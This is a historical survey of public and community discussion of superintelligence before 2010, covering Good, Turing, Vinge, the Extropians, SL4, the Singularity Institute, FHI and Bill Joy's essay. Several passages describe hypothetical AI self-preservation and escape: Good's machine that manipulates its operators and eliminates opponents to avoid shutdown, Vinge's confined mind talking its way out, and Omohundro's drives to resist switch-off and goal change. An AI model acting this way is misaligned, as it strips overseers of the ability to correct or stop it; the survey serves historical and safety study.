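# Public and media discussion of superhuman machine intelligence before 2010

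## What superhuman machine intelligence means and who first wrote about it

Superhuman machine intelligence means a machine that outdoes people at nearly every kind of thinking, not just at one task such as chess. Before 2010, a small number of mathematicians, writers, philosophers and programmers argued that engineers might one day build such a machine, and that the consequences could range from utopia to human extinction. The main argument had been published by 1965. Newspapers occasionally covered it, most researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) dismissed it, and governments hardly mentioned it.

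A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly all intellectual work. It does not have to be a machine, and the term "superhuman machine intelligence" covers only those that are. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a less demanding standard, met by a machine with the breadth of human ability rather than one built for a single task. A machine that could do everything a competent office worker does would be an AGI but still fall well short of superintelligence.

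An intelligence explosion is a process in which a machine able to design better machines starts a rapid chain of improvement. The idea and the phrase come from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked in secret with Alan Turing during the Second World War. The technological singularity is a predicted point in time after which technological change, usually through superintelligence, makes the future unlike the past and hard to foresee. The two are worth distinguishing because a singularity could arrive through a century of slow improvements without an explosion, and an explosion that ended early would not amount to a singularity. Many writers nevertheless treat them as the same thing. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, presents "technological singularity" simply as a later name for Good's explosion.

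Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who wrote science fiction, listed four routes to superhuman intelligence, not all of which rely on machines alone. Computers might "wake up", or large networks might do so together with their users. People might also become so closely linked to computers that they count as superhumanly intelligent, or biologists might improve the brain itself. Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, called work on networks and interfaces intelligence amplification, a term that covers any attempt to raise human intelligence through technology. He thought this was probably easier than building a separate machine mind, since evolution has already solved the hardest problems in people. He had hoped it would also be safer, but ended up unsure. One of his reviewers pointed out that a few amplified individuals would make a rather sinister elite,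 and Vinge added that millions of years of habit make humans treat competition as deadly.

### Good's argument of 1965

The classic statement of the machine case is a few sentences long. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
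2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The definition does not show that anyone can build such a machine. Good thought someone would more likely than not build one within the twentieth century, but a sceptic can reject that prediction and still accept the rest.

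If the machine exists, the premise about design looks almost trivial, since nobody doubts that designing a computer takes thought. The third step follows too, because people built the first machine, and a better designer ought to be able to improve on their work. The step from one improvement to an explosion is harder to justify. For that, Good needed a much stronger premise, that thought is the main limit on designing better machines and remains so from one generation of machines to the next. If progress depends mostly on slow experiments, or on factories and money, even a brilliant designer has to wait for them.

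Good's premise, as he worded it, is consistent with both an intelligence explosion and gains that level off. If the first machine takes two years to design its successor, and each successor takes half as long as the machine before it, the design times are two years, one year, six months and so on, and an unlimited number of generations fits inside four years. If instead the first redesign adds 10 per cent of the original machine's ability, the second 5 per cent, the third 2.5 per cent and so on, the total gain never reaches 20 per cent.

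Good knew that the chain might stall. Three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had allowed that machine intelligence might have a "ceiling", in which case people would have to be content with devices that were "merely fantastically useful" for tasks such as looking up information and translation. He thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling exists, but gave little reason. An editor of the volume objected that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make progress on them. In the failure Vinge later described, hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because nobody had managed to automate the design work behind it, and the world would have very powerful computers that never "woke up".

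Good's condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it presupposes that they already control it well enough to get an honest answer. He did not say how to bring that about. James Barrat, in an extract on Gizmodo, observes that people who quote the passage usually leave the condition out. They also tend to leave out the paper's opening sentence, in which Good declared that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". In the founding text on the subject, Good thus called for building the machine soon and mentioned the danger in a subordinate clause.

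Good's paper was also not easy to come across. According to his note, reproduced in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*, it grew out of talks at a conference on "biocommunications" in Los Angeles in October 1962 and at an engineers' meeting in January 1963. It came out in *Advances in Computers*, a series for specialists, and ran to 58 pages. The introduction and the section on the value of ultraintelligent machines take up the first six. Most of the rest is a theory of how the brain stores memory and meaning, which Good believed designers would need. He found it curious that people made his point about the last invention "so seldom outside of science fiction".

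### Turing, von Neumann and the earlier Good

A few people had come close to the idea earlier. The novelist Samuel Butler wrote in 1863 that machines would eventually hold supremacy over the world, and he recommended destroying them all. But he was reasoning from Darwin's theory of evolution, and computers did not yet exist.

Turing, who had laid the theoretical groundwork for the computer in the 1930s, said on BBC radio on 15 May 1951 that if a machine could think, "it might think more intelligently than we do" (quoted in Wilks 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). He was blunter in another text of that year, "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory". Once machine thinking had started, he wrote, it would not take long to outstrip "our feeble powers", and at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012), a timeline of early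 ideas about danger from AI, reprints the passage. Turing was thinking of machines that learn and improve, and he reached the same outcome as Good without the step in which machines design their successors.

The radio talk is a rare case where something is known about the audience. It was one of five talks by British computer pioneers on the Third Programme, the BBC's highbrow service. Jones (2004), in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, cites a 1949 estimate that a Third Programme broadcast usually drew around 90,000 listeners, when popular programmes on the other two services drew a few million. Most of Turing's fellow speakers tried to calm the discussion. Douglas Hartree, who opened the series, insisted that the machine carries out its instructions "literally and blindly". Jones found only one review of any of the talks, Martin Armstrong's review of Turing's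 in the BBC's own weekly. Armstrong disliked the idea of a thinking machine because it seemed to him to rest on "a misuse of words", and he did not consider what would happen if Turing were right.

The Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann often gets credit for the word "singularity", based on a single sentence by his friend Stanislaw Ulam. In a tribute after von Neumann's death, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. Ulam was paraphrasing from memory, and the sentence does not mention machine minds. Vinge conceded that von Neumann appeared to be thinking of normal progress.

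Von Neumann's lectures of 1948 and 1949 on automata, or abstract self-operating machines, are better evidence. He held that an automaton below a certain level of complexity can only build automata simpler than itself. Above that level the process can become "explosive", with each automaton producing others that are more complex and "of higher potentialities than itself". Muehlhauser rightly judges that this came very close to the idea of an intelligence explosion, but von Neumann was describing a threshold in complexity and reproduction rather than a machine that thinks its way to a better design. He left no estimate of when anyone might build such a machine.

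The complete idea first appears in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), a research lecture for IBM. One paragraph on page 17 of the technical report covers most of the later debate. Good wrote that people could put a good enough machine to work designing an even better one, and that at this point "an 'explosion' will clearly occur". Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and nobody would need to work any more. Whether this led to "a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race" would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

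Good's 1962 essay described how a superhuman machine might be built. He thought the main difficulty was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Going from there to a human baby would be largely a matter of expense, and a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more. The builders could then educate the machine, teach it how it was constructed and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one. Good noticed that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and proposed letting it enlarge itself instead. He wanted only one such machine to exist eventually, under the United Nations, because he feared that several would come into conflict. He guessed the date would be 1978. He wrote in a jocular tone ("Oracles of the world unite!"), which probably did not help readers judge how seriously he meant it.

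### The proposal of 1970

Good's *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970) appeared in the first issue of the *International Journal of Environmental Studies*. He sorted computers into thirteen generations, five of them still to come. He also repeated that an ultraintelligent machine was likely within a few decades, and suggested that someone start an association to deal with the dangers.

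He argued that even if the chance of getting such a machine soon was small, the repercussions would be so enormous, for good or ill, that it was not too early to consider them. He hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the implications and the safeguards by 1980.

He also addressed the most common reply, that people could always switch the machine off, with a story. The machine advises its owners on whom to appoint as its operators. It picks older men who have no fear of losing their jobs, and recommends paying them well. Later it replaces them with robots. It has its opponents ridiculed and, if need be, imprisoned or executed. In the early stages no one has an obvious reason to switch it off, because each piece of advice is sensible on its own. Good concluded that people had to watch the "motivation" of the machines, as they should with politicians. The story is still a good answer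 to the idea that a switch is enough, but it assumes a machine that already wants to stay on, and Good did not explain where that wish would come from.

Nobody founded the association, and a non-profit with roughly that purpose, the Singularity Institute, appeared only in 2000. Good's 1970 paper was briefly famous because he let slip some details of his wartime work with Turing. The first work known to cite it for its discussion of machine superintelligence is a book chapter, Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), which lists it among several earlier works on the question. The chapter appeared 42 years after the paper and 32 years after the date by which Good had hoped the matter would be settled. An earlier citation may still turn up, but Vinge's 1993 reference list, which includes Good's 1965 paper but not the 1970 one, also suggests that the later paper was overlooked. Vinge also remembered hearing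 in the 1960s of a moral rule of Good's about treating your inferiors as you would want your superiors to treat you. He could not find where Good had written it, and asked for help in his notes.

A few writers did discuss the subject. In 1966 Cade argued that any nation able to build a machine of superhuman intelligence would end up letting it make national policy, and that its rivals would then have to do the same or submit. In his 1974 article "The Ignorance Explosion", Julius Lukasiewicz repeated Good's opening sentence almost word for word, but changed "depends" to "may depend" and added that the machine might instead make the human race redundant. Good returned to the subject in 1982 and suggested that one might build the machine first and then ask it to solve the problems of ethics.

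These writings drew little debate. Muehlhauser's timeline has thirteen dated entries for the 130 years up to 1993, of which three are Good's and four open with a play, a story or a novel. He was collecting new arguments about catastrophe, so the list does not include everyone who mentioned the subject. When a reader complained that he had left out the sceptics, Muehlhauser asked for any criticism of the intelligence explosion from before 1993, and nobody in the discussion under his post offered any. The best-known objections of the period, such as those of the philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose, concerned whether a machine could have a mind. Hardly anyone published a reply to Good's further argument that a thinking machine could lead to an intelligence explosion.

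### Vinge's paper of 1993

Vinge gave the idea its lasting name and predicted when it would happen. He presented his paper on 30–31 March 1993 at VISION-21, a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. A slightly different version appeared that winter in *Whole Earth Review*. The paper's abstract opens with the forecast that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly after. A friend had reminded Vinge that AI enthusiasts had been making such promises for thirty years. To avoid a deadline that kept moving, he gave specific years, writing that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

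Vinge based his forecast largely on the steady growth of computer hardware, and he acknowledged that experts disagreed about how far the hardware had to go. At a workshop in August 1992 at Thinking Machines Corporation, a maker of supercomputers, most participants expected computers to match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest machines were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people assumed, which could leave the hardware short by a factor of ten billion. If this second minority was right, Vinge wrote, there might never be a singularity.

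Vinge thought Good had captured the essence of the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Such a machine, he argued, would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. He did not think people could control it by confining it. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over some years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally led to release. He thought built-in rules would fail too, because any rules strict enough to be effective would make the machine less able than an unrestricted one, and competition would favour the unrestricted one. For the same reason, he expected laws against the technology only to ensure that someone else got there first. He considered the physical extinction of the human race one possible result.

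Vinge believed that recognition of all this had spread through the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s, and he cited four works as evidence. Three are stories, one of them his own, and the fourth is a one-page column he wrote for *Omni* in January 1983. He predicted that critics of machine intelligence would continue to "have good press" until the hardware caught up with the brain. He also had the impression that radical ideas were reaching the wider culture in about eighteen months, when it had taken decades at the time he began writing in the 1960s.

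## The small community that discussed it from the 1990s to 2009

The Extropians, a group of transhumanists formed around 1990, took up Vinge's idea on their email list. Transhumanists believe that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and limited intelligence. Over the next two decades, members of the group started a second list, a non-profit, a research institute at Oxford and two blogs. Much of the sustained discussion of superintelligence before 2010 took place on these lists and blogs and at these organisations.

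### From the Extropians list to LessWrong

An archive of the list holds about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, according to *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*. That is about 45 messages a day. The author count excludes people who only read the list. AI was one of many subjects, along with Mars, politics, nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule) and cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later). The number who regularly argued about superintelligence must have been well below 2,000.

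The members were an unusual group, however. They included the economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler and Julian Assange, who later founded WikiLeaks. Lists of notable members usually also include Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, though being listed does not mean that either man wrote much.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had left school early and taught himself, thought that most people could not discuss the more extreme technologies coherently. He ranked ideas about the future by "shock level", or how far they were from what a listener already took for granted. He wrote that a gap of one level would produce enthusiasm, but a gap of four could get the speaker burned at the stake. Around 2000 he started the SL4 list, short for "Shock Level 4", for people who were no longer shocked by such ideas.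 An early member recalls in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* that the biggest topic was AGI, particularly whether it would be safe or dangerous by default. Yudkowsky argued that it would be dangerous. The list became less active after a couple of years, and its members moved to a chat channel, which also faded after Yudkowsky stopped coming.

Blogs revived the discussion. Overcoming Bias opened in November 2006, with Hanson and Yudkowsky as its main writers. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Bostrom's research group at Oxford, was affiliated with the blog, according to the Alignment Forum's *Future of Humanity Institute (FHI)*. The blog's official subject was errors of reasoning, but Yudkowsky also used it to set out his views on AI in a long series of essays. In early 2009 he moved to LessWrong, a new site where readers could post their own essays. The early SL4 member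 remembers that things "really picked up" then and that new people appeared.

Programmers who wanted to build an AGI had their own meetings. Ben Goertzel, an AI developer and another prominent figure from the SL4 years, organised a workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in May 2006. The first full conference, AGI-08, was held at the University of Memphis on 1–3 March 2008, and the second in Arlington, Virginia, a year later. Most speakers talked about how to design a general intelligence, and few discussed what would happen if a design worked.

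The same people were in most of these places, so ideas spread without anyone keeping track of who had them first. The best-known illustration of danger from AI is Bostrom's "paperclip maximiser" of 2003. Its owners set it to improve the output of a paperclip factory, and it turns the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. Five years earlier, in a comment on Vinge, Bostrom had imagined a superintelligence whose sole purpose was to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible. Yudkowsky and Anders Sandberg, a Swedish neuroscientist from the Extropians list, have both said that they may have come up with the paperclip example, according to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026).

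### The debate of September 1998

The Extropians' discussion of Vinge on 6–19 September 1998 is a good example of how they argued. Hanson, then a health policy researcher at Berkeley, set the topic. He complained that many people saw "big fast change coming" but few agreed on what it was or why they expected it. So he asked everyone to examine Vinge's version, and he passed Vinge's answers on to the list. A selection of fifteen posts, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), covers the main arguments.

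The longest dispute was about speed. Vinge held that computers can run simulations faster than the brain can, and that this would make progress look almost vertical from a human point of view. Hanson took him to mean that progress speeds up as processors do. He replied that progress had sped up greatly over a hundred thousand years while the processor, the human brain, stayed the same, and that the rate of progress had not increased much in the past century even though processors had become enormously faster.

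Hal Finney, a programmer who worked on encryption software and later received the first payment in bitcoin, defended Vinge. He wrote that computers can run simulations that are faster, larger and more detailed than any a mind can hold. He also thought there might be a threshold of computing power that the machines of 1998 were still too weak to reach. Finney suggested adding up all the thinking power on Earth, human and electronic. On the trends of the time, computers would supply most of it within a few decades. If they also had problem-solving methods as good as people's, the world's ability to solve problems would grow along with its computers. Hanson granted this for the sake of argument and calculated that this ability would double about every two years. An economy growing at that rate would expand by some 41 per cent a year, far faster than any on record, but Hanson was not sure this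 was fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

Yudkowsky, who had just turned nineteen, described faster growth. In an essay that Hanson quoted to the list, he supposed that human researchers need two years to double the speed of computers. Computers as capable as people would also need two years for their first doubling. They would then run twice as fast, so each doubling would take half as long as the one before. The times form a halving series, like the one that would make Good's explosion work, and computing power "goes to infinity" after four years.

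Hanson called it the closest thing to a coherent argument for explosive growth that he had seen. He then attacked its main assumption, that the time to the next doubling shrinks in proportion to the amount of thinking devoted to it. If all human thinking counts, hardware should have improved faster and faster as the population grew. But the population had tripled since 1930, and doubling times had not shrunk to match. If only the thinking of hardware researchers counts, doubling their number next year should halve the doubling time, which he thought no one would expect.

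Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the calculation as an illustration. It ignored nanotechnology and quantum computing, and it allowed only for faster thinking, though he expected the machines to think better too. His real claim was that once technology can raise intelligence, and intelligence improves technology, this feedback means the pace of human progress is no longer a guide. He had a point, because Hanson's evidence concerned larger numbers of ordinary minds, which are a poor test of what a much better mind could do. But as Hanson had already complained, Yudkowsky did not say how much progress a given improvement in thinking would produce, so the feedback could be strong or weak. Damien Sullivan, another member, pointed out that engineers were already using each generation of chips to design the next. He could see why growth might stay exponential, but not why it should become explosive.

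The members also disagreed about whether people could know anything about the world after a singularity. Vinge thought the change would very likely be as great as the difference between a human and a chimpanzee or a goldfish. Finney argued that people might still predict a few simple things about minds far beyond their own. A butterfly has no idea what a person is, he noted, but it avoids people as it avoids other large animals, and that simple model is often enough to save it. In an essay from the same year, Hanson rejected the goldfish comparison because people, unlike goldfish, can think abstractly. He saw little reason why someone could not explain a better mind's concepts to them. He thought the word "unknowable" had become a mental block that kept clever people from thinking about the subject, and he begged Vinge to disown it.

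Vinge's posts were more modest than his 1993 paper, which had given confident dates. He reduced his thesis to the claims that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that the progress it brings will be harder to understand than any in the past. He also ranked the possible outcomes, though he called it foolish to bet. He put a very sudden takeoff, arising from a large network of small processors, first. He put no singularity second, in a scenario where programmers never learn to manage complexity. Intelligence amplification tied for third with "Metaman", a gentle merging of people and machines into something like a global organism.

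Hanson gave up, writing "O.K. Uncle". As far as he could tell, Vinge meant only that big changes would come with superhuman minds, and was unwilling to defend his opinions about how soon or how fast they would happen.

Yudkowsky was less cautious. He wrote that with as much computing power as a human brain and the help of "a Manhattan Project", he could have a machine of superhuman scientific ability running within five years, and that the singularity would follow between one hour and one year later. With much less computing power, he would need ten years. He never got a project of that scale, so the forecast was never tested. He also described the debate fairly in a parody written in the style of the King James Bible. In it, a mathematician, a nanotechnologist, an economist and a "cognitive engineer" (himself) each interpret the singularity in terms of their own field. Many of them have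 "an amateur grasp of the others' fields", and each trusts his own most.

### Optimists, doubters and Yudkowsky's change of mind

Most of these people were not worried at first. Kurzweil expected steady exponential progress to end in a merger of people and machines, which he thought would be largely good. Max More, the philosopher who led the Extropians, looked forward to superintelligence but doubted that it would arrive abruptly. "I expect a Surge, not a Singularity", he wrote in 1998. He was sure that someone would eventually build a human-level AI, but he thought it would still have to wait for the results of experiments and would need money and the cooperation of slower people and organisations.

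Yudkowsky was at first the keenest enthusiast for the singularity. In a 1998 essay he warned readers that it had his first allegiance, and that if it came down to "Us or Them", he was "with Them". He reasoned that if moral questions have true answers, a superintelligence would be better than people at finding them and more likely to act on them. He concluded that programmers should not impose goals on it. If they told it to serve humans, it might come to understand "serve" or "humans" in a way they did not intend, and still follow the instruction as it understood it. His T-shirts said "Singularity 2005", which he described as a target date.

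Bostrom had already rejected part of this reasoning in his comment about the park benches. He thought a superintelligence would have the values its builders gave it, and would not adopt a worthier purpose just because it was intelligent. But he treated a machine with bad values as the result of a serious mistake, and did not suggest such a mistake was likely.

Over the next few years Yudkowsky came to accept the same premise but drew a much darker conclusion from it. He founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, to bring the singularity about sooner. At about the same time he began to work on what he called Friendly AI, the project of building a superintelligence whose goals are good for humanity. This began as a precaution but soon became the institute's main purpose. He now thought it was reckless to hurry, because a machine would not find good goals by itself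 and a mistake in its goals could end in a universe of park benches.

Bostrom brought the subject into a university. He had studied philosophy, mathematics and AI at Gothenburg, then physics and computational neuroscience, and in 1998 he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association. *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025) recounts that by 2001 he was writing about "existential risks", dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He held a British Academy fellowship from 2003 to 2005, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*. AI was one of several dangers he considered, so philosophers could take an interest in his work without first accepting any forecast about machines.

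Hanson stayed unconvinced. He and Yudkowsky argued the question again on Overcoming Bias in late 2008, at much greater length, but neither persuaded the other. By then Yudkowsky thought a single project's machine might improve itself fast enough to overtake the rest of the world. Hanson expected many projects to advance together and borrow from one another, as firms and countries usually had.

The old members are still divided over AI. In January 2026 More, Sandberg, Yudkowsky and the transhumanist writer Natasha Vita-More debated it online. Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. More argued that doing without AGI was also a risk, since people are already dying of old age. Mindplex's reviewer, who firmly supports building AGI, compared the event to "an Extropian revival festival".

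### Staff, budgets and donors

The Singularity Institute was tiny in its first years. It paid Yudkowsky through research grants from 2002 to 2005 and began paying him a salary in 2006, when donations rose sharply. In 2007 PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel gave $125,000, Robert Zahra gave $123,000 and Brian Cartmell gave $75,000. The Singularity Summit, the institute's public conference, cost about $102,000 that year. In 2008 the institute spent more than it took in, apparently by using up the previous year's surplus, and in 2009 it lost $118,803 to theft.

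ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a collection of tax filings under the institute's later name, has detailed figures from 2010 onwards. In 2010 the institute took in $914,898, including $756,002 in donations, and spent $644,669. Its net assets rose by $270,229 to $439,831, so they must have been about $170,000 at the end of 2009, or roughly three months' spending at the 2010 rate.

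Early in 2011 the charity evaluator GiveWell interviewed the institute about its work and finances. The notes in GiveWell (2011) list four full-time employees, with salaries from $36,000 to Yudkowsky's $80,000. Several fellows also received room and board, and some got $1,500 a month. The staff estimated their costs at about $500,000 a year and their income over the past year at $500,000 to $700,000. Both estimates are below the figures in the 2010 tax filing, so they were probably rough. Thiel had given $250,000 of the income, so the institute depended on him for between a third and a half of its money.

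FHI also owed its existence to one donor. James Martin, who had made a fortune in information technology and wrote books about the future, gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, then the largest gift in the university's history. Bostrom heard about Martin's plans from another philosopher, Julian Savulescu, and made his case to the university's development office. A small part of the gift paid for FHI, initially for three years. According to the Oxford Martin School's *The Future of Humanity Institute*, the school's direct funding ended in 2012.

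Bostrom hired three researchers with the first grant. One was Sandberg, who started in January 2006 and lodged in the same house as Bostrom. In these years they worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement, and the European Union funded a large project on improving human thinking. According to Ough, FHI did not turn much of its attention to AI until the early 2010s. Based on these figures, the two organisations together probably employed about ten people in a typical year before 2010, and perhaps half of them worked mainly on superintelligence.

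### What they published for scholars by 2009

Apart from a few papers by Bostrom, the community had produced little before 2008 that an academic would normally cite. Three substantial texts came out in 2008.

Yudkowsky wrote two chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a volume that Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković for Oxford University Press. One is about biased judgement. The other, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", opens with a warning against concluding too early that one understands AI. Yudkowsky argued that people tend to imagine a machine mind as a kind of person, but that human minds are only a tiny part of the range of possible minds, so nobody can assume that a machine will be kind, resentful or bored by a pointless task. In his view, its behaviour depends on what its makers built, which may differ from what they meant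 to build. He retold a story, possibly a legend, about army researchers who trained a network to spot camouflaged tanks. It had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones, because all the tank pictures were taken in cloudy weather.

The same chapter compares self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each splitting atom causes on average slightly less than one other atom to split, and grows if the average is slightly more than one. Similarly, an AI might improve slowly for years, then speed up sharply once each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of the same size. The comparison shows what Good's explosion requires and why slow progress beforehand doesn't guarantee slow progress later, but it doesn't show that any real machine would pass that point.

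Ough treats a later paper that Yudkowsky wrote with Bostrom as the entry of his ideas into academia, but these two chapters came first.

Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist trained in physics, published "The Basic AI Drives" in the proceedings of the Memphis conference. He supplied the explanation missing from Good's 1970 story of a machine that keeps its owners from switching it off. Omohundro's example was a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. If someone switches it off, it will play no more chess, so it has a reason to prevent that. It also has a reason to acquire more computers, which would improve its play, and to stop anyone from giving it a different goal. The robot would have these reasons even without malice or an instinct for survival, and so would a machine with almost any other goal. Omohundro concluded that sufficiently advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves,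 preserve their goals, gather resources and improve themselves unless their designers took steps to prevent it. His argument assumes that the machine pursues its goal consistently and plans well ahead, and a critic may doubt that real systems would.

Shane Legg's doctoral thesis at the University of Lugano, "Machine Super Intelligence", dealt with the more basic problem of defining intelligence in a way that applies to machines, without which people could hardly discuss superhuman machine intelligence rigorously. Legg and his supervisor, Marcus Hutter, defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. To make this exact, they imagined placing an agent in every environment that a computer could simulate, with a reward to collect in each. The agent's intelligence is the sum of its expected rewards, each multiplied by 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits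 of the shortest program that produces the environment. If that program is 10 bits long, the environment has a weight of 1/1,024, and every extra bit halves the weight. Simple environments therefore count for most, but an agent needs to do well in a great many to get a high score.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program. But the definition still gave "superhuman" a meaning that does not depend on resemblance to people. Legg ended the thesis with a discussion of the dangers of superintelligence, and two years later he co-founded the AI company DeepMind.

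### What isolation gained and cost them

Most conversations about superintelligence got no further than whether the subject was worth discussing. Because these people talked mainly to one another, they could skip that question and ask how fast a machine would improve, or where its goals would come from. They were also often better critics of the idea than outsiders. Hanson, More and Sullivan raised several good objections to the intelligence explosion in 1998 alone, whereas Muehlhauser's readers had offered none from before 1993. The list also brought together people who later worked for and wrote with each other. Bostrom, for example, knew Sandberg from the Extropians before he hired him.

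But outsiders had almost no independent source. The charity evaluator GiveWell wrote *Singularity Summit* in June 2010 because readers kept asking about the Singularity Institute, which had been founded ten years earlier. The writer said he knew about the issue only from LessWrong, Overcoming Bias and a conversation with the institute's president, Michael Vassar, all of which were part of the community itself. He was still interested, partly because so many people in the community thought critically about how to do as much good as possible.

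Even supporters had trouble finding the full argument. In 2011 one asked the institute to write up its reasons for expecting a very sudden takeoff, because Yudkowsky seemed to rely on many assumptions he had never explained in print. The early SL4 member says he became convinced that AGI was dangerous, then found that neither he nor the others could help because, as he puts it, they did not know how to think well. Yudkowsky became so frustrated with him over a piece of probabilistic reasoning that he wrote a guide to the subject. Yudkowsky then spent several years teaching people to reason, which built a loyal readership but did little to bring in established AI researchers.

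Later critics see a lasting pattern in this. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, argue that the field sustains itself through web forums, careers advice, forecasting and prize competitions, and that its moral convictions and its claims to knowledge support each other. They studied a far larger and richer movement than existed in 2009, so their findings apply only loosely to the earlier period. A close-knit group can also be right, and the 1998 debate was full of open disagreement. Evans (2023), in *Extropia's Children Redux*, traces cryptocurrencies, much of today's thinking about AI, some cult-like communities and a strand of reactionary politics to the Extropians list.

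FHI only partly ended the isolation. Its researchers published 22 journal articles and 34 book chapters between 2008 and 2010, across all their subjects. But Bostrom did not require his staff to teach, and he gradually put less pressure on them to publish in the usual academic ways. Niel Bowerman, later an assistant director, told Ough in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that the philosophy faculty valued much-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". This arrangement gave a few people unusual freedom to think about superintelligence, but other academics, who mostly learn of new work through journals and colleagues, could easily miss their ideas.

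## How the subject reached newspapers, magazines and book readers

Few newspaper or magazine readers would have come across the mailing lists and blogs where Yudkowsky, Hanson and Bostrom argued. They were more likely to meet the idea of superintelligence in Bill Joy's 2000 essay in *Wired*, Ray Kurzweil's books, reports from the yearly Singularity Summit, or a 2008 special issue of an engineers' magazine. A wider public learned from all of these that serious people expected machines to surpass humans, but in each case the discussion soon moved on to a related subject, such as nanotechnology or eternal life.

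### Bill Joy's essay of April 2000

In April 2000 *Wired* ran Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" as its cover story. Joy was chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a large computer company he had helped to found. He had also led the design of Berkeley Unix, an operating system that became standard in universities, and helped create the Java programming language. His record made the warning newsworthy, and so did its appearance in *Wired*. Brown and Duguid (2000), in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, found it surprising that the magazine ran the essay, because it had spent most of a decade cheering for digital technology.

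Joy had been reading Kurzweil. Dixon (2000), in *Manifest Technology*, told readers of a Princeton newspaper that Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* predicted that a personal computer would match the brain's processing power around 2020 and that people would merge with their technology. Joy accepted the trend but feared its consequences. He expected molecular electronics to keep hardware improving for another thirty years, so that by 2030 people could build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000 (twenty doublings, or one every eighteen months). Once someone had built an intelligent robot, he thought, it would be a small step to a robot species that makes evolved copies of itself.

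Joy saw a similar danger in genetic engineering and nanotechnology, whose products might also copy themselves. Unlike an atomic bomb, which takes rare materials and large factories, the new technologies would need only knowledge, so a small group or even one person could cause a catastrophe. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He proposed relinquishment, a worldwide agreement to give up some lines of research. He admired the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists had discussed arms control since 1957, but thought they had started about fifteen years too late and did not want to repeat the delay.

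Machine intelligence was one of three subjects in Joy's essay, and to many readers the least pressing. Dixon, who was sympathetic, found the concern about robots "more far-out" than the others because AI had made so little progress. Joy's interest in self-copying robots also differed from Good's argument. A robot that copies itself need not be more intelligent than the original, whereas Good's intelligence explosion requires each machine to be a better designer than the last.

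The replies began within days. Dixon lists a Wired News story of 5 April headlined "Valley to Bill Joy: 'Zzzzzzz'" and a Salon article of 10 April called "Killjoy". John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a social researcher at Berkeley, published a more considered answer on 13 April. They accused Joy of tunnel vision for looking at technology and leaving out the people around it. They recalled that in the 1950s enthusiasts expected a small nuclear plant in every home and pessimists expected nuclear apocalypse. Neither side took account of the protesters, regulators, treaties and worried neighbours that later slowed nuclear power "to a crawl". Genetically modified food, they added, had met similar resistance in the past year. They thought worry about robots was premature, because robots could not learn in any significant way and computer science was about as far as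 ever from a machine with the common sense of a five-year-old. They complained that futurists count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as if every step after the first were trivial.

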